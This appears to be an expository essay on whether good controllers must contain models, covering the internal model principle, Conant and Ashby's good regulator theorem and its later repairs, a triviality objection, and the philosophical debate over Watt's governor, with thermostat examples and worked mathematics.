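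The assumption is reasonable in a stable linear loop, because the effects of the starting state die away and leave one response to each signal. But suppose two thermostats, each with its own integrator and heater, control the same room. They settle at 20°C when their heaters supply 2,000 watts between them. The split might be 1,000 and 1,000 or 500 and 1,500, depending on where the integrators started. The pair regulates the room exactly, but it can settle in many states at the same outdoor temperature, so the weather does not determine the controller's state. The two integrators together still model the whole system, because the whole system includes the split between them. The linear theory excludes this loop as unstable, since nothing corrects a drift in the split.

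As Virgo and colleagues point out, the reconstruction requires the controller to observe the plant completely, which few organisms or robots can do. Even a thermostat senses the temperature of the air near it but not that of the walls.

Baltieri and colleagues also use the word "internal" carefully. Their modelling map is part of the theorist's description of the systems. Its existence shows that the controller's behaviour reflects the behaviour of the loop, but it doesn't identify a mechanism in the controller that does the modelling. They also show that the same map lets an observer treat the controller's states as beliefs about the rest of the system.

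### The on-off thermostat again

Unlike the linear theorem, the general principle allows the target to be a range. For example, the thermostat that switches a 4,000-watt furnace on at 19.5°C and off at 20.5°C keeps the room between those temperatures. If K contains every state with the room in that range, the thermostat regulates successfully by this standard.

The thermostat's only state is whether the furnace is on or off. If the furnace is on, the next state is "on" when the room is at 20°C and "off" when the room has just reached 20.5°C. Both situations are on target and have the same controller state, but the next states differ, so the autonomy condition fails.

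Even if the temperature sensor is counted as part of the thermostat, its next reading depends on the weather as well as on the thermostat's present state. With the furnace on and the room at 20°C, the room warms by 0.002 degrees per second if it is 0°C outside and by 0.0015 if it is −5°C.

The thermostat could keep the room inside the band without reacting to it only if it had a timer. Alternating 500 seconds on and 500 seconds off would work when the temperature outside is a steady 0°C, but at −5°C the same timer would let the room cool to about 15°C. The on-off thermostat works at both temperatures because it reacts to the room. Baltieri and colleagues describe a similar failure when there is noise and the target includes a margin for error, because the controller must keep reacting to the noise to stay within the margin.

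As with the linear theorem, then, nothing follows about whether the on-off thermostat contains a model.

A proportional controller without memory, with a gain of 19,900 watts per degree, holds the room within half a degree of the set point in ordinary weather. It has only one internal state, so its next state is always the same and the autonomy condition holds. The theorem about the whole system therefore applies, but the model it provides has a single state and cannot distinguish one condition of the environment from another. With a wide target, then, the theorem does not apply to the on-off thermostat and implies almost nothing about the proportional controller. It provides a substantial model only if the controller has memory and can stop reacting once it is on target, which in practice usually means exact regulation.

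### Attempts to improve the principle

*Seven Ways to Improve the Internal Model Principle* examines whether the general principle could become a selection theorem, a result that infers a system's internal structure from the behaviour that selection favours. The hope was to show that anything good at steering the world towards a goal must contain a world model. The essay accepts the proof but finds the principle unsuitable for this purpose. The first problem it lists is autonomy. In real control systems the error becomes small without reaching zero, and many controllers keep correcting themselves from observations. Treating small errors as zero might make the principle apply in some cases, but in a chaotic system the neglected errors could grow.

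Randomness in the environment can also prevent perfect regulation. If the counting exosystem occasionally skipped a number at random, the controller would be wrong at that step and recover at the next. This is good performance by most standards, but the system would keep leaving the target, because a controller that runs by itself cannot stay matched to a process that changes at random.

The essay also objects that the principle describes the controller only in good states. An agent that steers towards a goal must also handle bad ones. In the counting example, the conclusion covers the "+1" but not the "e" that corrects mistakes. The hypotheses also don't require the controller to act on anything, because the update map combines all influences into one function.

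Another objection is that the model is only correlated with the outside world, so a change to the world need not change the model. Wonham's requirement that the system return to the attractor from any starting state partly answers this. If someone moves the counting exosystem forward by one, the controller catches up at the next step. But the controller is off target while it catches up, and the theorem doesn't apply then.

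A proposal from 2026 drops the target set, autonomy and detectability. It imagines an observer who doesn't know how the whole system evolves but can ask, for each total state x, which state the controller would move to next. Call the answer the controller's plan, π(x). Since the controller is part of the system, its plan comes true:

γ(α(x)) = π(x)

The observer can therefore narrow the successor of x to the total states whose controller part equals π(x). The proposal defines the controller's internal model as this link from each state to its possible successors. If each state has only one possible successor, the controller is an exact model of the dynamics.

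In the counting example, the plan at w = 0 and c = 0 is to move to 1, which leaves three possible successors, one for each value of w. An observer who also knows that the system stays on target can rule out all but w = 1, and can recover the full dynamics on the target set in the same way. The proposal's own example is a controller that pushes a point along a number line towards 0, at most one unit at a time. The plans alone again leave several possibilities open, and knowing that the system never leaves a certain set of states removes some or all of the ambiguity.

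Unlike the original principle, this definition applies to the on-off thermostat. An observer who knows the thermostat's plan can tell whether the furnace will be on or off at the next step but learns little about the temperature, so the thermostat's model is very small. The definition treats having a model as a matter of degree and covers states both on and off target.

However, the proposal contains no new theorem, because the list of possible successors follows directly from the assumption that plans come true. It acknowledges that it can be read as a definition. It is still deterministic, and it doesn't require the controller to achieve anything, so even a controller with useless plans counts as having an internal model. It leaves open how much an effective controller's plans must reveal, as a question for later work.

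## Theorems that a good regulator is, or has, a model

The internal model principle assumes exact regulation and, in its usual form, implies that the controller contains a copy of the exosystem. Another family of theorems, which began with Conant and Ashby in 1970, assumes good regulation more generally and concerns whether the regulator is, or has, a model of the system being regulated. These theorems define "model" differently, and most disagreement about them is over the definitions, not the proofs.

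### Conant and Ashby's theorem

Conant and Ashby describe regulation with three variables. S is what happens in the system being regulated, R is what the regulator does, and together they determine the outcome, Z = ψ(R, S). S varies at random with fixed probabilities. A regulator is a rule that gives the probability of each action for each state of S. In one of their examples, a hunter shoots at a pheasant. S covers the movements of the bird and gun, R covers events in the hunter's brain, and Z is whether the shot hits.

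They call regulation successful if the entropy of the outcome is as small as possible. The entropy

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

measures in bits how unpredictable the outcome is, and it is zero when the outcome is always the same. This criterion rewards constancy, whether or not the constant outcome is a desirable one. A hunter who always misses does as well by this measure as one who always hits.

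The theorem states that, among the regulators that minimise H(Z), the simplest choose their action as a function of the system's state:

R = h(S)

"Simplest" here means without unnecessary randomness. For the proof, suppose that in some state s an optimal regulator sometimes picks an action that leads to outcome z₁ and sometimes one that leads to z₂. Shifting probability towards whichever outcome is already more likely overall would make the distribution of outcomes more uneven and lower its entropy, so the regulator wasn't optimal. In each state, then, all the actions that an optimal regulator uses lead to the same outcome. Keeping just one of these actions for each state leaves the outcomes unchanged and gives the function h.

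Conant and Ashby acknowledge that other regulators may do equally well while choosing at random between equivalent actions, but call them "unnecessarily complex". Virgo and colleagues point out that the theorem therefore doesn't establish the claim in the paper's title that every good regulator is a model.

### When the function is informative

Suppose S and R can each be 0, 1 or 2, and the outcome is Z = S + R (mod 3):

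| State S | Outcome if R = 0 | Outcome if R = 1 | Outcome if R = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

If the three states are equally likely and the regulator always plays 0, the outcome repeats S and has an entropy of 1.58 bits. To hold the outcome at 0, the regulator must play 0, 2 and 1 in states 0, 1 and 2. If it instead tosses a coin to choose between 0 and 1 in state 0, and plays the same actions as before in the other states, the outcome is 0 five times in six and 1 otherwise, with an entropy of 0.65 bits. Without the coin toss, the entropy is zero and the function h is one-to-one, so anyone who sees the regulator's action can work out the state of the system. The same is true of the regulators that hold the outcome at 1 or at 2.

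Now suppose the outcome doesn't depend on the system, so that Z = R. A regulator that always plays 0 keeps the outcome's entropy at zero, so it is optimal. Its action is a constant function of S, so it counts as a model under the theorem even though it reveals nothing about S. A regulator that copied the state, with R = S, would do as badly as possible, with an outcome entropy of 1.58 bits.

How much the regulator's action reveals about the system therefore depends on ψ, the way states and actions combine. Conant and Ashby claim in their abstract that the regulator is "isomorphic" with the system, which would require a one-to-one correspondence. They prove only that the regulator's action is a function of the system's state, and this function may assign the same action to some or all of the states. The function also need not reproduce any sequence of states over time, as an internal model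 does.

The mathematician John Baez criticised the theorem in a 2016 blog post. Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, cites the post for the complaints that the definitions of "model" and "goodness" are loose and that the proof does not clearly establish the main claim. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, calls the claim false if making a model means reconstructing a system's variables or structure from information about them, because the proof gives the regulator the exact state of the system and leaves it nothing to reconstruct. For example, if the outcome were S − R, a wire that passed S through unchanged would be an optimal regulator and would count as a model. Another online essay, *thoughts on the good regulator theorem*, finds the theorem correct but trivial.

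Conant and Ashby anticipated part of this. They conceded that "isomorphism" seems to have as many definitions as "model", and that one could apparently make almost any claim, including their title, true by adjusting the definitions. They still thought their case distinctive enough to state as a theorem.

### Why the theorem has no feedback loop

The proof compares regulators while keeping the probabilities of S fixed, which assumes that the regulator's actions don't affect S. An ordinary thermostat violates this assumption because it senses the outcome, the room's temperature, which depends on what the thermostat did a few minutes earlier.

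The proof would not cover the loop even if time were cut into short steps and the room's temperature at the start of each step were counted as part of S. The probabilities of S would then depend on the regulator's earlier actions, and would differ between the regulators being compared. The action that gives the most predictable outcome at one step might also make regulation harder at the next. Conant and Ashby say that their theorem also applies when the regulator learns of a disturbance only through its effect on the system. This changes how information reaches the regulator, but the proof still leaves out any effect of the regulator's actions on what it senses later.

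The thermostat with an outdoor sensor fits the theorem better. With the correct figure for the room's heat loss, it supplies 100(20 − T_out) watts, which is a one-to-one function of the outdoor temperature. Adding a constant 500 watts to this rule would hold the room at 25°C, and the regulator would be just as good by the entropy measure. Conant and Ashby give a biological example. When ice-cold air flows past a cow, the cow's blood temperature rises without falling first, because the nervous system senses the cold at the skin and reacts before any error occurs.

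Their claim that control by error must leave some variation holds if each disturbance is new and unpredictable, because a controller that waits for an error will always let some of the disturbance through. This doesn't conflict with the integrator, which removes the effect of steady cold completely, because that result assumes the disturbance comes from an exosystem. An exosystem follows a fixed law, so once the controller has settled, the disturbance contains nothing new for it to react to.

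### Limited memory and a goal revealed later

Wentworth repairs the theorem in stages. In the first, the regulator receives data X instead of the state S. If X determines S, the simplest optimal regulator responds the same way to any two values of X that imply the same state. If X does not determine S, Wentworth replaces minimum entropy with maximum expected utility, and the best action then depends only on the posterior, the probability of each state given X. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* also allows the outcome to be partly random even when the state and action are fixed.

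These versions show only that the regulator behaves like one that first estimates the state. A lookup table from readings to actions would behave identically without estimating anything.

Wentworth splits the information into two parts so that the regulator must contain the estimate. The regulator observes X, stores something about it in a memory M, and loses access to X. It then receives a message Y, which determines the goal, and must act on M and Y alone.

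Suppose a controller gets a weather reading in the morning and decides in the evening whether to protect some pipes. Frost would do 100 worth of damage to unprotected pipes, and the controller learns the price of protection only in the evening. It should pay whenever the price is less than 100 times the probability of frost. If the price were always 50, the controller would need to remember only whether the chance of frost was above 50%, which takes one bit. But if the price can be anything up to 100, a morning reading that implies a 30% chance of frost has to leave the controller in a different memory state from one that implies 40%, because at a price of 35 it should pay only in the second case.

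The regulator therefore needs different memories for different posteriors, provided that the possible goals are varied enough. Wentworth's condition is that any two different posteriors require different actions under at least one possible goal. Two readings that both imply a 30% chance of frost require the same decision at every price, so a regulator that stores as little as possible doesn't distinguish them. Its memory then corresponds one-to-one with the posterior. Without the limit on memory, the regulator could keep the entire reading, which would determine the posterior but also include irrelevant detail.

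This is a much stricter sense of "contain" than Conant and Ashby's, because the information has to be inside the regulator before it acts. But the regulator can encode the information in any way, and the posterior describes one unknown state at one time, not how a system changes. The regulator still acts only once, without feedback. A thermostat with a fixed set point always has the same goal, so the theorem doesn't require it to store anything. Theorems about AI agents use a similar idea, that an agent needs a model if it could be given many different goals.

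*Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For* argues that a regulator has to model only what affects its outcomes, or even just how good those outcomes are. For an agent that makes a series of decisions, an accurate estimate of each option's value can be enough, without any description of the environment. A reply, apparently by Wentworth, fully accepts this point for the original theorem and at least partly for the repaired one. The point is consistent with the frost example, where the controller doesn't need to remember the wind unless a later goal depends on it.

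A stronger result follows if the controller must predict accurately rather than regulate well. In *An Internal Model Principle For Robots*, Weinstein, Alshammari and colleagues (2024) consider a robot whose internal state determines what its sensors will read, whatever actions led to that state. They prove that if the robot can get from any situation to any other, its internal states are equivalent to the environment's, in that matching states give the same readings now and after any sequence of actions. An ordinary regulator, such as a thermostat, can do its job without predicting its next reading.

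### Regulation as compression

Ruffini drops probabilities over system states and treats the world W and the regulator R as two deterministic computer programs. They exchange symbols for a fixed number of steps and produce a record x, such as a list of room temperatures. The complexity of the record, K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. A temperature that stays in a regular pattern has a short description, while one that follows the weather has a longer one. The regulator is good if it makes the record simpler than it would be with the regulator switched off:

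Δ = K(record with regulator off) − K(record with regulator on) > 0

Ruffini says that the regulator contains a model of the world if the two programs share information:

M(W:R) = K(W) + K(R) − K(W, R) > 0

In other words, describing both programs together takes fewer bits than describing them separately. This makes Silas Barta's shared-information proposal precise. The world here includes the plant and the exosystem. Ruffini argues that even an on-off thermostat qualifies, because its rule reflects that heating raises the temperature and that conditions change slowly.

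The theorem asks which pairs of programs could have produced an observed record. Before the observation, each extra bit in a pair's shortest description halves its probability. After the observation, a pair that does produce x has a probability of roughly 2^(K(x) − K(W, R)). With the regulator off, the world program can print the off record by itself, so K(W) must be at least as large as that record's complexity, apart from a constant. Substituting this gives

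P(W, R | x) ≤ C · 2^(M(W:R) − K(R) − Δ)

for some constant C. Ruffini then drops K(R), which leaves a looser but still valid bound:

P(W, R | x) ≤ C · 2^(M(W:R) − Δ)

If switching the regulator on saves 100 bits, any particular regulator-world pair that shares only 20 bits has a probability of at most about 2^(−80). Ruffini concludes that a large saving, Δ, makes it exponentially unlikely that the regulator and the world share little information.

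The bound doesn't support this conclusion once K(R) is included. The two programs can't share more information than the regulator contains, so M(W:R) − K(R) is never much above zero. The full bound therefore limits the probability of every pair to about 2^(−Δ), including pairs that share a lot. Any specific complex world is improbable, so the conclusion depends on the total probability of all the pairs that share little.

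That total can be large. For example, a machine might store a random string of n bits, print it when its input is 0, and print only zeros when its input is 1. A regulator that always sends 1 saves about n bits but contains no information about the string. Each such machine has a probability of about 2^(−n), but there are 2^n of them, one for each string, so their total probability doesn't shrink as n grows. A large Δ is therefore compatible with a regulator that has almost no information about the world.

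Ruffini's appendix gives similar examples for single runs. In one, the world multiplies the result of an arbitrarily complex calculation by the regulator's output, so a regulator that sends 0 makes the record all zeros. The appendix also shows that knowing both the regulator and the fact that it succeeded can shorten the description of the world even if knowing the regulator alone doesn't. Its example is a string W that has a 1 wherever two independent random strings, R and E, differ. R alone gives no information about W, but R and E together determine it. Ruffini treats such cases as reasons for a probabilistic theorem and regards a gap that persists across many tasks as cumulative evidence of a model, although an off switch would also produce such a gap.

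When a regulator and its world share information, the amount doesn't show what the information is about, which could be the furnace, the weather or the set-point schedule. The measure is symmetric, so a room has as much information about its thermostat as the thermostat has about the room. It also doesn't show whether the regulator uses the information. Ruffini states explicitly that the definition does not require any part of the regulator to copy the world's dynamics.

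K(x) cannot be computed in general, but the comparison is still a practical measure of regulation. An experimenter can compress the two temperature records with ordinary file-compression software and compare the lengths of the compressed files.

### Being a model and having one

Virgo and colleagues presented their theorem at the Artificial Life conference in October 2025. Researchers in that field have built many simple agents that perform tasks with no apparent model, which makes a universal claim about regulators hard to accept. Virgo and colleagues keep the claim universal by redefining "model".

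In Conant and Ashby's theorem, the regulator *is* a model in the sense that a function maps each state of the system to an action of the regulator, so the regulator behaves like a simplified copy of the system. In the newer theorem by Virgo and colleagues, the regulator *has* a model in the sense that a function maps each state of the regulator to a set of possible states of its environment, which an observer can read as the regulator's belief. Virgo and colleagues take the terms "being" and "having" a model from Seth and Tsakiris, but admit that their own case might count as "being" a model in the original usage, because the observer supplies the interpretation.

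At each time step, the agent takes an action that depends only on its state x. The environment moves from state y to a new state y′ and returns a sensor value s, and the agent moves to a new state x′ that depends on x and s. The observer also chooses a good set G of the pairs (x, y) that count as success. For a thermostat, G depends only on the room's temperature. For an animal, G could instead depend on the animal's own body temperature, and the theorem would still give a model of the animal's environment.

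The agent is a good regulator if some non-empty set F of pairs lies inside G and is forward-closed, meaning that if the present pair is in F, so is the next one. A system that starts in F therefore stays in G forever. This is a weaker demand than Wonham's, because the system doesn't have to reach F from outside it, the error doesn't have to vanish, and the agent doesn't have to observe the environment completely.

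The belief assigned to an agent in state x is the set of environment states that accompany x in F:

B(x) = {y : (x, y) is in F}

These beliefs have to be updated consistently. A reasoner who knew that the environment's state was in B(x), and who knew the action and the resulting sensor value, could list the states that the environment might now be in. The beliefs are consistent if B(x′) always includes every state on that list. B(x′) may also include other states, because Virgo and colleagues allow the reasoner to forget.

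The central step of the proof is that F is forward-closed if and only if the beliefs are consistent. By definition, (x, y) is in F exactly when y is in B(x). Forward closure means that whenever (x, y) is in F, the next pair (x′, y′) is too. Equivalently, whenever y is in B(x), y′ is in B(x′), which is the consistency condition.

The goal G translates in the same way into sets N(x), where N(x) contains the environment states that count as success when the agent is in state x. F lies inside G exactly when B(x) lies inside N(x) for every x, which an observer can interpret as the agent always believing that its goal is met. F is non-empty exactly when B(x) is non-empty for at least one x. An agent is therefore a good regulator if and only if an observer can interpret it as having consistent beliefs according to which it succeeds.

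The proof translates between two descriptions of the same facts, which is why it needs so few assumptions. For the same reason, the theorem shows nothing about the inside of the regulator beyond the fact that it regulates. Virgo and colleagues regard the observer as essential to the theory. The observer decides where the agent ends and its environment begins, what counts as success, and which forward-closed set to use if there are several. The environment can even be hypothetical, so an agent that would regulate well in some imagined world can be interpreted as believing that it lives there.

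A doorstop shows how trivial a model can be. It has one state, no sensors and one possible action. The theorem assigns it a single belief, F, which never changes. The environment and F may both be complicated, but nothing about the doorstop varies with them. Virgo and colleagues call this a trivial interpretation and see little reason to take it seriously. They contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue and whose next action depends on those beliefs. They expect many systems of interest to lie between the two.

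Conant and Ashby concluded that designers of regulators should begin by building a model. Virgo and colleagues reject that advice because people design doorstops without first modelling doors.

### The thermostat's beliefs

The on-off thermostat is one of the intermediate cases. Suppose the room's temperature is a whole number of degrees, rising by one in each step the furnace is on and falling by one in each step it is off. The sensor reports the new temperature after each step. The thermostat switches the furnace off at a reading of 21, switches it on at 19, and leaves it as it is at 20. It succeeds if the room stays at 19, 20 or 21.

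If the furnace is on at 19, the room warms to 20 with the furnace still on, and then to 21, where the furnace goes off. The room then cools to 20 with the furnace still off, and then to 19, where the furnace comes on again. The four pairs in this cycle, (on, 19), (on, 20), (off, 21) and (off, 20), form a forward-closed set inside the good set. No other set works, because starting with the furnace on at 21 takes the room to 22, and starting with it off at 19 takes the room to 18.

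The belief for each state is the set of temperatures that go with it. "On" means the room is at 19 or 20, and "off" means it is at 20 or 21. The table contains a check for every reading that can occur.

| State and belief | Possible temperatures after one step | Reading | What the reading implies | New state and belief |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On: {19, 20} | {20, 21} | 20 | {20} | On: {19, 20} |
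| On: {19, 20} | {20, 21} | 21 | {21} | Off: {20, 21} |
| Off: {20, 21} | {19, 20} | 20 | {20} | Off: {20, 21} |
| Off: {20, 21} | {19, 20} | 19 | {19} | On: {19, 20} |

In each row the new belief includes the temperature that the reading implies, so the updates are consistent. Every row also involves some forgetting. A reading of 20 identifies the temperature exactly, but the thermostat's single on-off memory can't store it.

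These beliefs are small but not trivial, because they change with the readings and because knowing whether the furnace is on rules out one of the three temperatures. But no component of the thermostat stores the facts that heating adds a degree and idling removes one, which are part of the observer's description of the room.

If a more powerful furnace adds two degrees per step and nothing else changes, the room goes from 19 to 21, cools to 20 and then 19, and repeats the cycle. The furnace is now on only when the room is at 19, so "on" means {19} and "off" still means {20, 21}. The thermostat is now apparently certain of the temperature whenever it is heating, although nobody has altered it. If the furnace instead cooled the room by a degree per step, no forward-closed set would fit inside the good set, and the theorem would attribute no beliefs about that room to the thermostat.

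Kennaway's claim that the thermostat contains no model is therefore compatible with the theorem, under which it has one. Kennaway is describing what is inside the device, while the theorem is about how the device's two states correspond to the temperatures of a particular room.

### Internal models as beliefs that ignore observations

A regulator with an internal model also has beliefs of this kind. Bayesian filtering is a way to track a hidden state that changes over time. A filter holds a belief about the state, predicts how the state will change, and corrects the prediction with each new observation. Baltieri and colleagues use a version that lists the possible states without assigning them probabilities. They prove that every internal model, as the general principle defines it, can be interpreted as a filter of this sort.

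The general principle's map takes each state of the modelled system to a state of the controller. When the controller is in a given state, its belief is the set of all system states that the map takes to that state. When the integrator in the heated room has settled at 2,000 watts, its belief is the set of all combinations of weather, guests and insulation that need 2,000 watts. When the counting controller is at 1, its belief is that the exosystem is also at 1.

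The resulting filter is odd because observations are "essentially ignored". Once on target, the controller runs by itself, so its next belief depends only on its present belief. To make this consistent, the filter uses a blurred model of the system's dynamics. Where the real system moves to one state, the blurred model allows every state that the controller can't distinguish from it. Under this model, an observation never narrows the belief further. If each controller state corresponds to only one system state, as in the counting example, there is no blurring and the belief is always exact.

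The beliefs from an internal model also never overlap, because the map sends each system state to only one controller state. The on-off thermostat's beliefs do overlap, since a room at 20 is compatible with both "on" and "off". No function from the room's temperature to the thermostat's state could produce these beliefs, so the thermostat has a model of the temperature but is not itself a model of it. Baltieri and colleagues conclude that the internal model is a special case of the filtering interpretation.

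The difference appears when the signals stop changing. A counting controller that is on target keeps a correct belief when its error signal is stuck at zero, but an on-off thermostat with its sensor stuck at 20 has a false belief within two steps.

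## When matching dynamics count as a model

Two accurate clocks in different towns have matching dynamics. Each position of the hands on one clock goes with exactly one position on the other, and both clocks advance by the same rule. Anyone who reads one clock knows what the other shows now and will show at any later time. Each clock is therefore a model of the other, by the definition in the general internal model principle. But if someone moves the hands of one clock forward an hour, the other carries on as before.

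Matches are even easier to find if the observer may group states together. Suppose an observer treats all the states of a thermostat as a single state, and does the same with the planet Jupiter. Each system then has one state that always leads to itself, so the two match, as would any other two systems grouped this way. Wonham's theorem requires a separate controller state for each state of the exosystem, but only after merging the exosystem states that the controller never distinguishes, which leaves a single state if the controller distinguishes none of them.

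Most people who say that an animal or a machine contains a model of its world therefore can't mean only that its dynamics match the world's.

### The triviality argument

The philosopher Imran Thobani develops this worry in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*. The general principle counts a controller as containing an internal model if it meets two criteria. While the system is on target, the controller's present state must determine its next state, and each exosystem state must go with a different controller state. Thobani describes systems that meet both criteria but contain no model in any ordinary sense. If these examples work, the criteria are too permissive, and a proof that good regulators meet them is no evidence that good regulators need models. Conant and Ashby's criterion would fail too, because it is weaker still and even a constant action can meet it.

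Thobani objects less to the mathematics than to how other fields use it. One example is a guide for robotics students that cites both theorems as showing that learning the best policy entails learning a model. Another is a 2013 psychology article that appeals to Conant and Ashby to support the idea that brains must imagine possible futures, although neither theorem concerns imagination.

Someone who accepts the examples can look for a better definition of a model, give up the concept, or accept that models are nearly everywhere. Virgo and colleagues lean towards the last option, allowing that a doorstop has a trivial model. Thobani wants a better definition.

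One example is a bicycle with a suspension spring. The exosystem is the ground under the front wheel, the plant is the frame, and the spring is the controller. Regulation counts as perfect when the frame is not moving up or down. The ground follows a fixed law in which each change in height is half the one before, until the changes become small enough to stop. For example, a first rise of 0.4 is followed by rises of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, and then the ground stays level. Each ground height compresses the spring to a different length, and the length stays constant on level ground, so both criteria hold.

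But the spring's length matches the ground only because the ground constantly pushes on it. If the wheel is lifted, the spring's length no longer depends on the ground. In this way the spring resembles the device that read the counting exosystem directly instead of counting for itself. The spring is also an odd regulator, since the frame stops moving because the ground becomes level, whatever the spring does.

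An obvious fix is to require that the exosystem not affect the controller while regulation is perfect. Thobani replies that people who cite the principle would then have to check that brains and robots meet this condition, and they don't usually check. Thobani also points out that the condition does not exclude a rock on a beach.

### The rock and the waves

Waves hit the beach at times 0, 1, 2 and so on, alternately high and low. If the wave at time 0 is high, it throws the rock far up the beach, where no later wave reaches it. If that wave is low, it drags the rock to the seabed, where the rock stays. The rock also contains a clock, perhaps a predictable pattern of radioactive emission.

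The rock's state consists of its clock reading and its location. The current wave is high when the rock is on the beach at an even time or on the seabed at an odd time, and low otherwise. Grouping the rock's states by whether the current wave is high or low gives two grouped states that alternate exactly as the waves do. Since no wave affects the rock after time 0, it meets the criteria even after the repair.

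The waves do not have to be simple for this to work. If an exosystem follows a fixed law, its state at any moment depends only on its starting state and the time elapsed. The exosystem's present state therefore follows from the state of any object that has a clock that never repeats and a permanent record of the exosystem's starting state. If an observer groups together the object's states that occur with the same exosystem state, the groups will match the exosystem's states one to one. Thobani adapts this construction from a debate about whether a rock can be said to run every computer program.

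Thobani replies that to forecast the waves from the rock, a person would have to recognise the groups without looking at the sea, and that each group is an infinitely long list of clock readings. This is not convincing for alternating waves, because "even on the beach or odd on the seabed" is a short rule that anyone could apply. It works better for an exosystem with a complicated law, because the forecaster would have to calculate the law's effects step by step to get from the starting state and the time to the present state. That calculation would contain the model, and the rock would supply only the time and the starting state. The integrator in the heated room needs no such decoding, because it settles at the number of watts the room needs and the heater can use that number directly.

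### Use, and replies for the principle

Thobani proposes that a genuine model must make predictions that an agent can use. Some variable in the model has to stand for a variable in the target, and the controller must be able to use the match between them to succeed at its task. On this view, whether something is a model depends partly on who or what uses it. A model may also need to be able to run without input from the target, but perhaps only to some degree. Thobani notes that a controller with error feedback is never completely cut off from that input, since any new error brings the signal back.

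A defender of the principle can reply that the rock satisfies the theorem's conclusion but not its hypotheses. Wonham requires the system to reach the target from every starting state. This excludes the rock, as it excludes unconnected clocks, because a delay of one beat in the waves would leave the rock permanently out of step. That is a good defence of the theorem, but it doesn't help people who quote only the conclusion, which omits this requirement.

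Harwood's online explanation of the principle gives a second reply, that the theorem's assumptions are meant to hold in real controllers that are doing their job. This is convincing for the heated room, where exact regulation forces the thermostat's state to vary with the heat the room needs. It is less convincing for the bicycle, where the frame needs nothing from the spring once the ground is level, so we can't tell from success there what the spring contains. Requiring robustness wouldn't change this, because a stiffer or softer spring would also stop moving on level ground.

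The integrator also partly meets the demand for usable predictions. Its value sets the heat, and the room stays at 20°C because the value is right. One can read the value as a forecast that the room will need the same heat in the next moment as it does now. However, the integrator doesn't compute this forecast separately before using it to set the heat. Whether it makes predictions depends on whether supplying the right heat before any error occurs counts as predicting how much heat the room will need.

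Many researchers want a model like Craik's, which lets an organism try out actions before taking them. Thobani quotes a 2019 review of biological control by McNamee and Wolpert that takes this view. An integrator does not let an organism try out actions, so it is not a model in this sense.

### Redrawing the controller

Engineering diagrams provide another cheap way to find a model. Suppose a diagram shows a controller with two blocks. The block M is a model of the plant, which takes the controller's own action u and predicts its effect on the measurement, Mu. The block Q takes the error e plus this prediction and produces the action:

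u = Q·(e + M·u)

Solving for u shows that the two blocks together act as a single controller with the transfer function

C = Q/(1 − M·Q)

Engineers use this layout deliberately and call it internal model control, although the model in question is of the plant and not of the exosystem. But the algebra also works backwards. Take any controller C and any plant model M, and set

Q = C/(1 + M·C)

For a controller C and a plant model M, let Q = C/(1 + M·C), where 1 + M·C is not zero. Then 1 − M·Q equals 1/(1 + M·C), and Q/(1 − M·Q) equals C. A diagram can therefore show any controller as containing a model of almost any plant.

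The proportional controller for the heated room supplies 400 watts per degree of error. In steady weather each extra watt makes the room 0.01 degrees warmer, so an accurate model is M = 0.01. This gives Q = 80, and the redrawn controller is u = 80·(e + 0.01u), which simplifies to u = 400e. A badly wrong model, M = 0.0475, would suit a room that loses only about 21 watts per degree. It gives Q = 20, and u = 20·(e + 0.0475u) also simplifies to u = 400e. The same amplifier can therefore be drawn with an accurate model of its room or with a model of a much better insulated room, so labeling a block "model" proves nothing about the device.

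Redrawing the controller can't change its overall transfer function, including its poles. For the integrator C = 1/s and the plant 1/(s + 2), using the correct plant as M makes the other block Q = (s + 2)/(s + 1)². Using the wrong plant, 1/(s + 5), gives Q = (s + 5)/(s² + 5s + 1). Both pairs combine to 1/s, with a pole at 0. The argument undermines the claim that a controller contains a model of its plant when the only evidence is a diagram or the controller's response to errors. It doesn't affect the linear theorem, which is about the poles the controller needs.

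An engineer can still open the device to check whether it has a separate plant model. If the controller with Q = 80 has separate physical components for Q and M, disconnecting M will cut its output from 400 watts per degree to 80. A plain amplifier has no such component to disconnect. Cichella and Marconi's controller, which runs a copy of the plant, would pass this check. Researchers who look for models inside neural networks intervene on internal states for a similar reason.

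### Watt's governor

Much of this argument among philosophers has been about the governor that James Watt fitted to his steam engines in the eighteenth century to keep their speed steady under changing loads. The engine's flywheel turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each with a metal ball at the end. As the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and the arms rise, which partly closes the steam valve. As the engine slows, the arms fall and the valve opens.

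In the standard simplified equations, the engine settles when

cos ψ = G/k and n²ω² = g/(l·cos ψ)

where ψ is the angle of the arms, G the load, ω the engine's speed, g the strength of gravity, l the length of the arms, n the gear ratio and k a constant that relates the arms' position to the engine's torque. Combining the equations shows that the settled speed is proportional to 1/√G. If the load grows by 21%, the engine settles about 9% slower. Like proportional control, the governor leaves a steady error, so the internal model principle doesn't require it to contain anything. The philosophers' dispute is over whether the angle of the arms represents the engine's speed.

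In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder argued that the steam-engine governor does its job without representations. He contrasted it with an imaginary computer that does the same job using representations. The computer repeatedly measures the speed, compares it with the desired speed, calculates a change in steam pressure and a valve adjustment, and makes the adjustment. Van Gelder thought the governor was a better prototype for the mind than the computer. In *The dynamical hypothesis in cognitive science* (1998), he condensed the wider view into the slogan "cognitive agents are dynamical systems" and defended it as an open empirical hypothesis.

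Bechtel (1998), in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, replies to each of van Gelder's arguments. Van Gelder observed that explanations of the governor never mention representations. Bechtel answers that they don't need the word, because they already treat the angle of the arms as standing in for the speed of the flywheel. The valve can't respond to that speed directly, so Watt added the arms to convert it into a form that the linkage to the valve could use. Van Gelder also objected that a correlation between angle and speed isn't enough for representation. Bechtel agrees, and adds that a representation also needs a user. In the governor, the user is the valve, which opens or closes in response to the information the arms carry about the flywheel.

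Van Gelder's next objection was that the angle doesn't even correlate properly with the speed, because the arms lag behind whenever the speed changes. Bechtel first replied that a representation can be inaccurate. A later paper, Bechtel (2011), *Representing Time of Day in Circadian Clocks*, prefers an answer by Nielsen, who rearranged the equation of motion for the arms to give the speed at each moment:

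(nω)² = (ψ″ + (g/l)·sin ψ + r·ψ′)/(cos ψ·sin ψ)

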